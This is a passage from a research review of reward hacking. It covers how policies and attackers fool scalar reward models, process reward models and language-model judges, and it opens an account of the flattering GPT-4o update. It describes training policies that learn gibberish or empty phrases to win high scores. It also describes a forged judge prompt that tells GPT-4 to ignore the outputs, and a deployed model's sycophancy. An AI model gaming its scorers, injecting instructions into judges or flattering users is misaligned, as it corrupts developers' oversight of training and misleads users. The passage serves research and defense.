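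Adv-RM wrote four answers to each prompt and submitted the one with the largest r₁ − λr₂, so its 100% rate is per prompt, and single answers would presumably do a little worse. The two 8-billion-parameter reward models differed only in the random seed that set the order of their training data, but the attacker still found answers that one scored highly and the other scored very low. The errors it exploited must have come largely from chance differences between training runs, like the disagreements that Eisenstein and colleagues measured between reward models trained on the same comparisons.

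### Three leading reward models and three judges

For a more realistic test, Bukharin and colleagues attacked three reward models near the top of RewardBench. Two are NVIDIA models with 70 billion and 340 billion parameters; most of the team worked at NVIDIA. The third is Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model, built on Google's Gemma 2. The attacks on the Skywork model and the larger NVIDIA model used NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter model as the second scorer. The attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model used an in-house model instead.

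No gold reward exists for these models, so the team used human and language-model judges. Four annotators compared about 50 pairs of answers per method without knowing which attack had produced each answer, and they could call a pair equal. Two language models judged 128 pairs. The table also includes the annotators' judgments of the simpler attacks.

| Attack and judge | Skywork 27B | NVIDIA 70B | NVIDIA 340B |
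|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-RM, human annotators | 100% | 83% | 79% |
| Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 | 99% | 71% | 76% |
| Adv-RM, Llama 405B | 99% | 24% | 82% |
| Policy trained for too long, human annotators | 20% | 24% | 18% |
| Synonyms, human annotators | 20% | 13% | 18% |

The paper's introduction summarizes this as success rates of over 80%. That is slightly too high for the 340-billion-parameter model even with human judges, and it doesn't fit the 70-billion-parameter model at all when Llama 405B is the judge. The human samples are also small enough that a measured 79% is compatible with a true rate of about 68% to 90%, so the annotators' results don't show that either NVIDIA model is harder to attack.

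General strictness probably doesn't explain why Llama 405B confirmed only 24% of the attacks on NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter reward model, because it confirmed 99% and 82% of the attacks on the other two targets. The judge and the reward model may miss the same flaws, since NVIDIA built the reward model on Llama 3.1 and the judge comes from the same family, but the team did not test this.

The judges disagreed even more about synonym swaps. On Skywork's model, DeepSeek-R1 counted 56% of those attacks as successful, the annotators 20% and Llama 405B 2%. Those pairs differ little in quality, so the outcome depends on the judge's habits. Adv-RM's advantage over the simpler attacks is still clear with every judge, because each comparison between methods uses a single judge.

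Adv-RM found a different weakness in each target. Skywork's model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt. NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter model gave high scores to long answers with nonsense in the middle, and its 340-billion-parameter model gave them to text without punctuation. The attacker found these weaknesses without being told what to try, which is the method's main practical advantage over hand-made tests like those of Wu and colleagues, whose 28 changes cover only what the designers thought of.

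### Do attacks carry over to other reward models?

Adv-RM's attacks mostly did not transfer between reward models. Bukharin and colleagues saw weak transfer involving Skywork's model and none between the two NVIDIA models. The method accounts for part of this. Attacks on the 340-billion-parameter NVIDIA model were rewarded for scoring badly with the 70-billion-parameter one, so they were unlikely to fool it. For attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model, a different model supplied the second score, so their failure to transfer is better evidence that the weaknesses are specific to each model.

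Relying on a second scorer also limits what Adv-RM can find. If both reward models overrate confident answers, the attacker gets no reward for a confident wrong answer. The team acknowledges this limitation. Adv-RM is designed to avoid errors that many reward models share, though these would transfer best.

An attack with no such built-in bias against transfer did transfer to other models, though its targets were language models acting as judges. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a language model trained to write preambles, short texts placed before another model's prompt, so that the other model's answers would score highly. The paper reports that training used only one judge, Command R+, but three others (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku) also scored these answers higher than those from competing attacks.

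Measuring how much reward models agree in general doesn't require an attacker. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every possible one-token answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is the word or word fragment that a language model handles as a unit. The models had 2 to 27 billion parameters, and their vocabularies contained about 128,000 tokens for those built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2. Unlike a trained attacker, this exhaustive search is guaranteed to cover every one-token answer.

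Two models from the same developer gave different results. The 2-billion-parameter model ranked "LOVE" first, at +4.6, and "felicity" second, with slurs and words for violence at the bottom. The 3-billion-parameter model ranked "freedom" first and gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of computer code. Both ranked words for minority groups near the bottom, even though the question was cheerful. Christian and colleagues think this is probably because such words appear disproportionately in the rejected examples of safety data, so the reward model learns to penalize the words themselves.

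The comparison between reward models and people covered over 7,000 things, people and concepts from a website where visitors vote on which of two they rank higher. Kendall's τ measures agreement as the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It averaged 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the human votes. Leaving ties aside, two reward models therefore agreed on about 78% of pairs, and a reward model agreed with people on about 65%.

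The models disagreed widely even about the top answer. Five ranked "Unconditional love" first, one ranked "Sports bra" first and another the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. "Black people" came about 200th in the human ranking and 6,591st on average in the models' rankings. The website's visitors aren't a representative sample, and they saw pictures and could ask for context, so their ranking should differ somewhat from a reward model's. Still, an error shared by most of the ten models is the kind that would let an attack on one work on another.

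Reward models with similar positions on RewardBench ranked the tokens most alike, and sharing a base model added a little to the similarity. Many of the models also gave higher scores to common English words, even after Christian and colleagues controlled for how positive the words are. This effect was significant in two to eight of the ten models, depending on the wording of the question. It is unlikely to come from human preferences and is more plausibly a bias left over from pretraining. This is consistent with Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that reward models from the same pretraining run agree more often.

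Some answers scored well whatever the question. The word "sonder", which means the realization that strangers have lives as complex as one's own, scored highly as an answer to both what the best thing ever is and what the worst thing ever is. So did "depends" and "impossible". An attacker could use such words on many prompts.

### From one token to a few

Trying every combination of two or three tokens would take far too long, so Christian and colleagues searched for longer answers with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method other researchers developed to get chatbots to break their safety rules. It starts from an arbitrary string and uses the reward model's gradients to estimate which replacement tokens would change the score most. It then tries some of the best candidates, keeps a good one, and repeats, without changing the number of tokens. The method needs the reward model's weights, while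 Adv-RM and the gibberish attack described below need only its scores.

On the 2-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring three-token string was "LIFE." preceded by two asterisks. It scored +9.4, about twice the score of the best single token. Double asterisks mark bold text, one of the known shortcuts, and they appeared in many of the best strings, along with emoji. For the similar question "What is the best thing ever?", a search over a longer string reached only +9.7, with a broken sentence about authentic love that ended with a greeting to a friend.

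The highest-scoring of these strings are ungrammatical but do respond to the question, and strings of code scored lowest. Among short answers, then, this reward model's highest scores go to text that a person can recognize as an attempt at an answer. Kwa and colleagues used a faster, related method on a 7-billion-parameter reward model and found 133-token strings with only modestly high scores. Neither search provides much evidence about long answers, because gradient methods change one token at a time and easily get stuck.

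### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

The most extreme scores came from TOMPA (Token Mapping Perturbation Attack), which trains a policy using the scores of altered versions of its answers. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) describe the attack in *Beyond Semantic Manipulation*, an early version of *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*. A reward model identifies each token by its number in a fixed vocabulary, and different models number their tokens differently. Number 5,000 may be a common word in one model's vocabulary and a fragment of computer code in another's. In ordinary RLHF, software therefore turns the policy's tokens into text and splits that text again using the reward model's vocabulary, which preserves the meaning. TOMPA instead uses a fixed rule to replace every token the policy produces with a different one before the reward model scores the answer. It leaves the prompt unchanged.

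The early version used one token-mapping rule, and the current version compares two. Identity mapping keeps each token's number but decodes it with the other model's vocabulary, so a policy built on Qwen attacks a reward model built on Llama, or the other way round. Random permutation shuffles a vocabulary once before training and applies the same shuffle to every answer.

The rule is meant to move the policy away from ordinary language. A policy starts out writing fluent text, and reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the policy writes, so it almost never samples a page of gibberish and never learns how gibberish scores. Under TOMPA, everything the policy writes reaches the reward model as gibberish, so writing fluently doesn't raise the score. The policy keeps whichever choices do raise it, and those choices correspond to strings of tokens that no language model would normally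 produce.

Zhang and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter policies to attack two of Skywork's newer reward models, which also have 8 billion parameters. The reward model built on Llama 3.1 ranked first on RewardBench 2, and the one built on Qwen3 ranked sixth. The team trained the policies using GRPO with no KL penalty on 10,000 prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT, with eight answers of up to 2,048 tokens per prompt. They then tested the policies on 100 other prompts, again with eight answers each, and counted an answer as successful if it scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

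| Answers | Llama-based model: average score | Success rate | Qwen-based model: average score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +17.48 | | +8.12 | |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| TOMPA, identity mapping | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| TOMPA, random permutation | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

Under the Bradley–Terry rule, a 16-point lead over GPT-5, as with identity mapping on the Llama-based model, means that about one person in ten million would prefer GPT-5's answer. Yet when asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, one policy produced names from programming libraries mixed with fragments of several languages. This output scored +43.75, while GPT-5's story scored +30.63.

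The random-token results rule out the explanation that these reward models overrate anything strange. In the run with random permutation on the Llama-based model, the policy's first answers averaged −18.15, well below random tokens, and only nine of 800 scored higher than GPT-5's. By the end of training, all 800 did. The permutation rule stayed the same throughout, so the whole improvement came from what the policy had learned.

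The trained policies also scored consistently. With identity mapping on the Llama-based model, the worst of eight answers to a prompt averaged +32.2 and the best +35.0. The policy had evidently found a kind of gibberish that scores well on nearly any prompt. TOMPA's failures seem to have depended more on the prompt than on luck. On the Qwen-based model with random permutation, 57 of 800 answers scored below GPT-5's, and 48 of those came from six prompts on which all eight answers failed.

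Answer length unexpectedly affected the scores. Zhang and colleagues cut the identity-mapping answers for the Llama-based model to various lengths, in steps of 256 tokens, and scored each piece. The shortest pieces scored below zero, and none up to 1,792 tokens long reached GPT-5's average. The pieces averaged about +7 at 1,792 tokens and above +30 at 2,048. The team concludes that these answers score high only when they are long enough.

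However, their test can't separate the effect of length from that of content. Cutting off the end of an answer shortens it but also removes whatever the policy wrote there, and training had rewarded only complete answers. Removing 256 tokens from the beginning instead would help distinguish the two, but they don't report trying this. Limiting answers to 1,792 tokens would have stopped this policy, though one trained under that limit might have found shorter gibberish.

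Identity mapping also has a quirk that makes its results less general. Qwen's vocabulary is larger than Llama's, and the early version replaced any token number too large for Llama's vocabulary with the last number in it. The sample answer for the Llama-based model repeats one reserved marker over and over, a token that Llama's developers set aside and that ordinary text never contains. This marker is probably that last entry, and a developer who strips such markers from the input might well disrupt the attack. Random permutation needs no such adjustment and scored even higher on this reward model, so the quirk can't explain all of TOMPA's success.

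### Could ordinary training reach the same text?

TOMPA shows that a top-ranked reward model gives some gibberish very high scores. It doesn't show that a policy in normal training would find that gibberish, and there are good reasons to think one usually wouldn't.

One explanation is that a normal policy starts with fluent answers that already score fairly well. To reach the gibberish by small steps, it would have to pass through text that scores far worse, and reinforcement learning moves away from such text. TOMPA's policies started with low-scoring text, so they had no high score to give up.

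A KL penalty adds a second obstacle, and a calculation by Kwa and colleagues allows a rough estimate of its size. The best string from their search had a log probability of −1,340 under a Llama 2 chat model, or 10.1 nats per token over its 133 tokens. That is close to the 10.4 nats per token expected from picking tokens at random from Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000. At the same rate, 2,048 tokens of gibberish would have a log probability of about −20,600. Even a weak penalty of β = 0.01 would then subtract about 206 points from an answer that beats GPT-5's by 26 points at best. The true penalty is probably smaller, because TOMPA's answers are full of repeated fragments, which language models assign higher probability. It would have to be about eight times smaller for the gibberish to keep any advantage.

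Adv-RM's readable attacks are closer to what training could produce, because the attacker started from an SFT model and wrote ordinary text. But its reward included a term that no developer would use, which rewarded answers for scoring low on a second model. When Bukharin and colleagues removed that term and trained for too long, human annotators judged the result a successful attack about a fifth of the time. That rate is a better guide to what careless RLHF would do to the same three reward models, since Adv-RM's 79% to 100% success rate comes from an attacker trained to look for errors.

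Both attacks need many scores. One pass through TOMPA's training prompts takes 80,000, and the early version made ten passes. Training an Adv-RM attacker took 12 hours on 16 GPUs, as long as the team's ordinary policy training. This is practical for a developer testing a reward model, but an outsider would have to get as many scores from someone else's system, which could limit queries or return only a decision to accept or reject.

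An outsider with that access has one advantage over a policy in training, because the text a person submits isn't subject to a KL penalty. When a reward model screens training data or moderates content, the remaining safeguard is to check the input before scoring it, which neither team tested. Adv-RM's filter selects successful attacks rather than defending against them, and Zhang and colleagues leave defenses to future work.

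A filter that rejects text to which a language model assigns very low probability would presumably catch gibberish like TOMPA's, judging by the probability of the string that Kwa and colleagues found. It would be less effective against an answer that copies the prompt or omits punctuation, and a short stretch of nonsense in a long answer changes the average probability only slightly. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar problem with attacks on language-model judges. Detection missed only 4% of the texts from an older attack that works on any input, but people rarely noticed anything wrong with answers from the trained attack.

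## Are process reward models and language-model judges as easy to fool?

Yes, and some attacks on them are simpler than attacks on scalar reward models. A process reward model scores each step of a solution separately, and one policy in training earned a nearly perfect score from such a model by writing a single empty sentence. A language-model judge is a general language model prompted to grade an answer, compare two answers, or decide whether an answer matches a reference. Leading judges have often accepted a colon as a correct answer to a mathematics problem.

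Developers use process reward models and language-model judges where no program can check the work exactly. A program can compare a final answer with a known result, but it can't tell which line of a written argument went wrong. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that quality in medicine and science depends on several things at once, including correctness, completeness and safety. Exact checkers also reject many correct answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested rule-based checkers for mathematics in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average, often because of a difference in format, such as 0.5π instead of 90°. They rejected more when stronger models wrote the answers.

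### How a process reward model turns steps into a score

Given a problem x and the steps z₁ to z_t written so far, a process reward model estimates

q(z_t is correct | x, z₁, …, z_t),

a probability between 0 and 1. Developers then need a rule for combining the steps. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM looks for the first error, so its lowest step score stands for the whole solution. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM estimates at each step whether the solution will succeed, so its last score serves. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, suggests log q as the reward for each step.

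Each rule rewards a different kind of gaming, as three invented solutions show.

| Solution | Lowest step | Average of steps | Sum of log q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps that score 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.80 | −1.01 |
| The same solution with six trivial steps added, each scoring 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.91 | −1.07 |
| One sentence that claims nothing and scores 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.01 |

Padding pays only under the average. The empty sentence wins under all three rules, because nothing in it is wrong.

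*ScalePRM* (2025) reports similar behavior in training. When the average step score made up 40% of the reward and a verdict on the whole solution made up the other 60%, solutions grew longer as the reward rose. Under another rule, with no penalty tied to the number of steps, solutions shrank to a single step. Some policies tried the problem, failed, and then added a different problem that was already solved, and the scorer gave this full marks.

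Agents have the same problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, describes web agents that earned a reward for each step and so kept filling in form fields without ever submitting the form. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a video-editing agent kept gathering evidence and often stopped before committing to a result. Its process reward kept rising after the 30th update while its outcome reward fell. Lowering the weight on process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30 reduced the problem and kept the early guidance.

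### Three levels of pressure on process reward models

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested the Skywork and Qwen models with fixed edits, then an optimized attack, then reinforcement learning.

The fixed edits start from solutions in ProcessBench, a set of worked solutions with human-labeled errors. GPT-4o rewrote them in eight ways, four that kept the meaning and four that broke the link between problem and solution or inserted a false assumption. A good scorer should ignore the first four and lower its score sharply for the others. The table gives the average change in score for six of the edits on 7-billion-parameter models.

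| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Solution rephrased | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Solution made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Numbers in the problem changed, solution left alone | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption inserted in the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Problem replaced by an unrelated one | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Problem removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that these models detect fluency more than they verify reasoning. The table supports this better for Skywork's model, whose scores barely changed in response to a false assumption, than for Qwen's, which usually penalized one. The evidence on unrelated problems is unclear because the main text reports that Skywork's model reliably detected the swap and Qwen's mostly missed it, while the averages differ slightly in the opposite direction. Some of the original solutions also contained errors, so their scores may already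 have been too low to drop much.

In the optimized attack, Tiwari and colleagues searched for a string of 100 tokens that raises the score of flawed solutions. They started with a blend of all possible tokens at each position and used the scorer's gradients to improve it, while a growing penalty forced each position to settle on one token. They put the string after the solution for Skywork's models, but between the problem and solution for Qwen's, because text after the first error can't affect a score based on that error. They optimized the string on eight flawed solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, and tested it on eight from AIME 2025.

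| Process reward model | 2024 solutions: without → with the string | 2025 solutions: without → with the string |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.237 → 0.954 | 0.305 → 0.924 |
| Skywork, 7 billion parameters | 0.287 → 0.346 | 0.320 → 0.377 |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 0.658 → 0.437 | 0.287 → 0.245 |

The attack worked well only on the smallest model. Its strings consisted mostly of formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore". Against Qwen's model, the search ended with a lower score than it started with, so the search itself failed and an effective string may still exist. Eight solutions is also a very small sample.

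Reinforcement learning fooled the process reward models the most. Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on the AIME 2024 problems using GRPO, with a process reward model's score as the only reward. With Skywork's smaller model, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 3% to 4%. With Qwen's model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

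They also measured how much of the gain under Skywork's model came from style. On new problems, the trained policy's solutions scored 0.641 on average and the original policy's scored 0.246. Rephrasing the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics lowered their average to 0.472, which removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% can't be mostly better mathematics either, given the policy's accuracy. Fixed rephrasing had barely changed the scores of ordinary solutions, so a test on those would have missed this effect of style.

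Such a small policy can solve almost no AIME problems to begin with, so the experiment shows that the reward can rise without any gain in accuracy, but not how much accuracy a more capable policy would lose. Tiwari and colleagues did not run a comparison in which the policy was rewarded for correct final answers.

### Phrases and forged prompts that win over a judge

In *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) searched for short phrases that raise the grade of any text. They tried every word in an English word list, kept the one that raised the grade most, and repeated this for the next word. They ran the search on FlanT5-xl, a 3-billion-parameter model that graded summaries and dialogue replies from 1 to 5. Adding four words raised the average overall grade from 3.73 to 4.74 for summaries and from 2.93 to 4.63 for replies. On some tasks, the same phrases also fooled Llama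 2, Mistral and GPT-3.5, which were not used in the search.

Judges that compared two texts were harder to fool. The chance that FlanT5-xl would choose the text with the added phrase rose from 50% to between 51% and 57%. Raina and colleagues suggest that a phrase has to work against every competitor in a comparison, which is harder than finding one input that the model overrates. They also tried to detect attacked texts by how improbable they were under a language model. The F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that were correct, ranged from about 0.70 to 0.82. Half the test texts carried an attack, so flagging every text would have scored 0.67.

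Comparing answers doesn't protect a judge from an answer that rewrites the question. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted "null models", programs that return the same text whatever the user asks, to three benchmarks with GPT-4 as the judge. Sixteen texts that praised themselves or asked for a high rating almost never won, but a text that imitated the layout of the judge's prompt did win. It told the judge to ignore the outputs above, then presented a fake task, "Output nothing", with two blank answers. When the answers were identical, GPT-4 tended to choose the first, which carried the cheater's label. Another part of the text covered cases where the benchmark swapped the order.

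This text won 76.8% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0 after the benchmark's correction for length. Adding a prefix found by random search raised the rate to 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified real model. The improved text also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, both above the best verified model. Zheng and colleagues needed to know the judge's prompt layout but not the benchmarks' questions. Removing that layout's markers from submitted answers would presumably block this version of the attack.

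Someone can fool a judge of agents without forging a prompt, by rewriting the reasoning that agents often record alongside their actions. In *Gaming the Judge* (2026), adding claims of progress that the agent hadn't made raised the rate at which GPT-4o and another judge accepted failed attempts by 20 to 30 percentage points. Making only the style more confident raised it by 5 to 10 points. Judges that reasoned better about images were harder to fool, because they relied more on the visual evidence.

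### Checkers that accept an empty answer

Language-model judges can be fooled even when they only have to compare an answer with a known correct one, which should be their easiest job. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy with Qwen2.5-72B as the checker, and the policy's answers collapsed to fewer than 30 tokens. The policy had learned to write openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which earned the reward without any solution after them.

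They then tried ten such "master keys" on five sets of questions. The keys included a blank space, a period, a colon and the word for "solution" in several languages. The checker received the question, the correct answer and the key. Every acceptance was a mistake, because no key contained an answer.

| Checker | Average acceptance rate | Highest rate for any key and question set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
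| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained on 160,000 checked answers | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with 20,000 empty openings added (Master-RM) | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Claude 4 Sonnet did worst when the answer was a blank space, which it accepted as correct for 57.7% of a set of high-school mathematics problems.

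For the proposed fix in the last row, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labeled these sentences as wrong answers and added them to the training data. Master-RM's agreement with human graders stayed about as high as before. Most of the improvement came from the ordinary checking data, which had already reduced the average from 12.6% to 1.1%. The training sentences also resemble the test keys, although none is identical, so the result is weaker evidence about other attacks, such as misleading text at the end of an answer.

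Leaving the question out of the checker's prompt also reduced false acceptances, though Zhao and colleagues recommend this only for mathematics, because judging other answers often requires the question. For Qwen2.5-72B, the average acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to 0% on school arithmetic, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on one set of general questions. A plausible explanation is that the large model solves an easy problem itself, finds that its result matches the reference, and approves the answer without properly reading it. That would also fit how acceptance varied with size among Qwen models. It was lowest at 0.5 billion parameters, where the model could barely check answers, then rose, fell at 7 to 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

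Huang and colleagues saw a checker fail in a similar way during training. They had a 1.5-billion-parameter model recheck answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. With an ordinary model as the second checker, the policy's average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks reached 57.3%, compared with 55.0% for the rules alone. They then trained the second checker, which raised the share of correct answers it recognized from 49% to 62%. The policy trained against this more accurate checker peaked at only 55.6%. After about 450 training iterations, the policy's reward surged, and GPT-4o's ratings of the same answers soon fell steeply. Most of the answers that fooled the checker were single symbols, such as an opening brace, or long runs of gibberish.

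The ordinary checker could also be fooled. When Huang and colleagues tested it directly, it accepted empty symbols 23.6% of the time, but the policy never learned to exploit this. They guess that the policy was too weak, in which case a stronger one might have succeeded.

The two sets of experiments produced different results for Qwen2.5-72B, which accepted empty symbols only 0.4% of the time in Huang and colleagues' test. The questions, symbols and prompts all differed. The prompt alone can make a large difference. In Zhao and colleagues' test, leaving out the question was enough to reduce this model's acceptance of master keys on school arithmetic to 0%, so a single acceptance rate describes a model together with its prompt.

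### Grading against a rubric

For open-ended tasks, developers now often write a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt, and have a judge mark each one as met or not. If criterion k has weight w_k, and g_k is 1 when the judge marks it as met and 0 otherwise, the reward is

R = Σ w_k g_k / Σ w_k.

Criteria that describe faults count as met when the answer avoids those faults. Splitting quality into small questions makes the judge's work easier to inspect, but the policy can still exploit the judge's mistakes or anything the questions leave out.

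Mahmoud and colleagues separated the two. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions with either a weak grader, GPT-4o mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, and had a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 regrade the answers. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the training grader newly marked as satisfied and measured the share that all three panel models rejected.

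With the weak grader, that share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend. The weak grader gave about seven times as many false credits, but both graders made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a compound requirement, inferred a statement that the answer never made, or accepted a related topic in place of the exact claim. The panel isn't a perfect reference, and Mahmoud and colleagues trained each policy only once.

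A better grader didn't solve the second problem. When the panel compared answers using the medical rubrics, it preferred the policy trained with the strong grader on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, the same three models preferred the untrained policy on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and under 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. If nine equally weighted criteria ask for particular content and a tenth forbids false statements, an answer that adds three of the requested points and gets one wrong gains 0.3 and loses at most 0.1.

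Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They show the policy the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how probable those answers are for the same policy without the rubric. This probability rises while the policy is learning the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, it peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's reward, while the weak graders' scores kept rising to the end.

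How soon a policy finds a judge's bias seems to depend on how often the favored feature appears in good answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases by adding 0.5 to the judge's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature. On instruction-following tasks, the policy began to exploit a bonus for certain words at about step 116, one for a particular format at step 301, and one for self-praise at step 478. Early in training, the odds of the words appearing were slightly higher in successful answers than in failures, while the odds of self-praise were only about half as high. The policy did not exploit two of the eight planted biases, probably because it rarely produced those features by chance. A policy trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1 on a health benchmark, compared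 with 47.4 for one trained without a bonus. The bonus was as large as the clean score that counted as completing a task, so natural biases probably take longer to have such effects.

Two proposed defenses change the rubric or what the judge sees. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random part of the criteria at each training step, so that a model can't rely on a fixed template to satisfy the same ones every time. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) favors criteria that a program can check and shows the judge only the context needed for each one. Neither defense adds criteria that the rubric's writer forgot.

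### Does reasoning before grading help?

Reasoning before the verdict helps some judges and harms others. Zhao and colleagues asked two Qwen judges to reason first and took a majority vote of five attempts. For the 72-billion-parameter model, the average acceptance rate for master keys fell from 66.8% to 50.9%. It fell from 51.4% to 5.3% on one set of general questions but rose from 87.6% to 95.5% on school arithmetic. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the average rate rose from 12.6% to 40.4%.

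Huang and colleagues found that checkers that give a verdict directly were much harder to fool. The 3-billion-parameter xVerify, for example, accepted wrong answers in at most 1.1% of trials for any of six representative attacks, whereas their own trained checker, which reasons first, accepted 10.6% to 35.0%. xVerify also remained reliable through a full training run, with its reward staying within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. They attribute the difference to an attacker's ability to steer the reasoning, for example with a prefix asserting that the answer is correct. Master-RM, which also gives direct verdicts, fits this pattern.

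*SLMJury* (2026) found a similar weakness in small judges. Six adversarial personas moved the accuracy of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 by only 0.08 points when it was allowed almost no reasoning. A "strict" persona lowered the accuracy of Phi-4-mini from 87.6% to 75.7% with a budget of 8,192 reasoning tokens, because the model began to doubt correct answers.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained with reasoning judges still did better according to a stronger reference judge, provided that the training judges had learned from the reference judge's reasoning and used enough reasoning effort. With enough training, however, Llama 3.1 8B learned patterns that fooled two much stronger judges, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1. Reasoning therefore improves judgments of ordinary answers more reliably than it protects against unusual ones.

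### Which weaknesses the three kinds of scorer share

All three kinds of model can reward the form of an answer without its content. The sentence that Tiwari and colleagues' policy settled on is almost identical to one of the master keys, which GPT-4o accepted for 53.6% of school arithmetic problems. The two models failed for different reasons. The process reward model had no false step to penalize, while GPT-4o was given the correct answer and should have rejected a response that contained no answer. The gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found for scalar reward models, by contrast, scored well only when it was long.

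Accuracy on ordinary examples is a poor guide to robustness for judges too. Huang and colleagues' more accurate checker was the one that failed in training, and the judges in *Gaming the Judge* had similar accuracy on unaltered records but differed widely in how they reacted to altered ones.

Other weaknesses are specific to one kind of evaluator. Only a process reward model gives the policy a reason to change the number of steps. A judge reads the answer as part of its prompt, so it can follow instructions placed there, but a scalar reward model has no mechanism for doing so. A scalar score usually has no upper limit, so a policy can keep gaining by exaggerating the same flaw, whereas step probabilities and yes-or-no verdicts stop at 1. This cap limits the size of the false reward, but a policy can still reach it and lose all its accuracy, as happened with the Qwen process reward model.

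Like the direct checkers that resisted attack, scalar reward models produce a score without reasoning first, yet trained attackers fooled all five that they targeted. Huang and colleagues tested xVerify with fixed patterns and one training run, not with a search aimed at it, so its advantage may shrink under a stronger attack.

Attacks on judges seem to transfer to other models more easily than attacks on scalar reward models do. Raina and colleagues' phrases worked on models they had never queried, and the master keys worked on models from several developers, while Bukharin and colleagues' attacks on reward models mostly failed to transfer. Someone who wants to attack a judge they can't access can therefore develop the attack on a different one.

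## What has a flawed scorer done to language models in practice?

Flawed scorers have made ChatGPT flatter its users and mention goblins throughout its answers, and they led Anthropic to discard three days of training on one of its models. Sometimes the scores didn't match what people wanted. In the flattery case, the scorer rewarded answers that people did like, but their approval was a poor guide to quality. A more robust reward model would help with the first problem but not when the scorer is trained to reward the wrong thing. These cases come from commercial training, so they are stronger evidence than small comparisons such as Shen and colleagues' study of two policies trained on Stack Exchange questions.

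### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it favored pleasing users over giving honest or useful answers. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

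OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals at once. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

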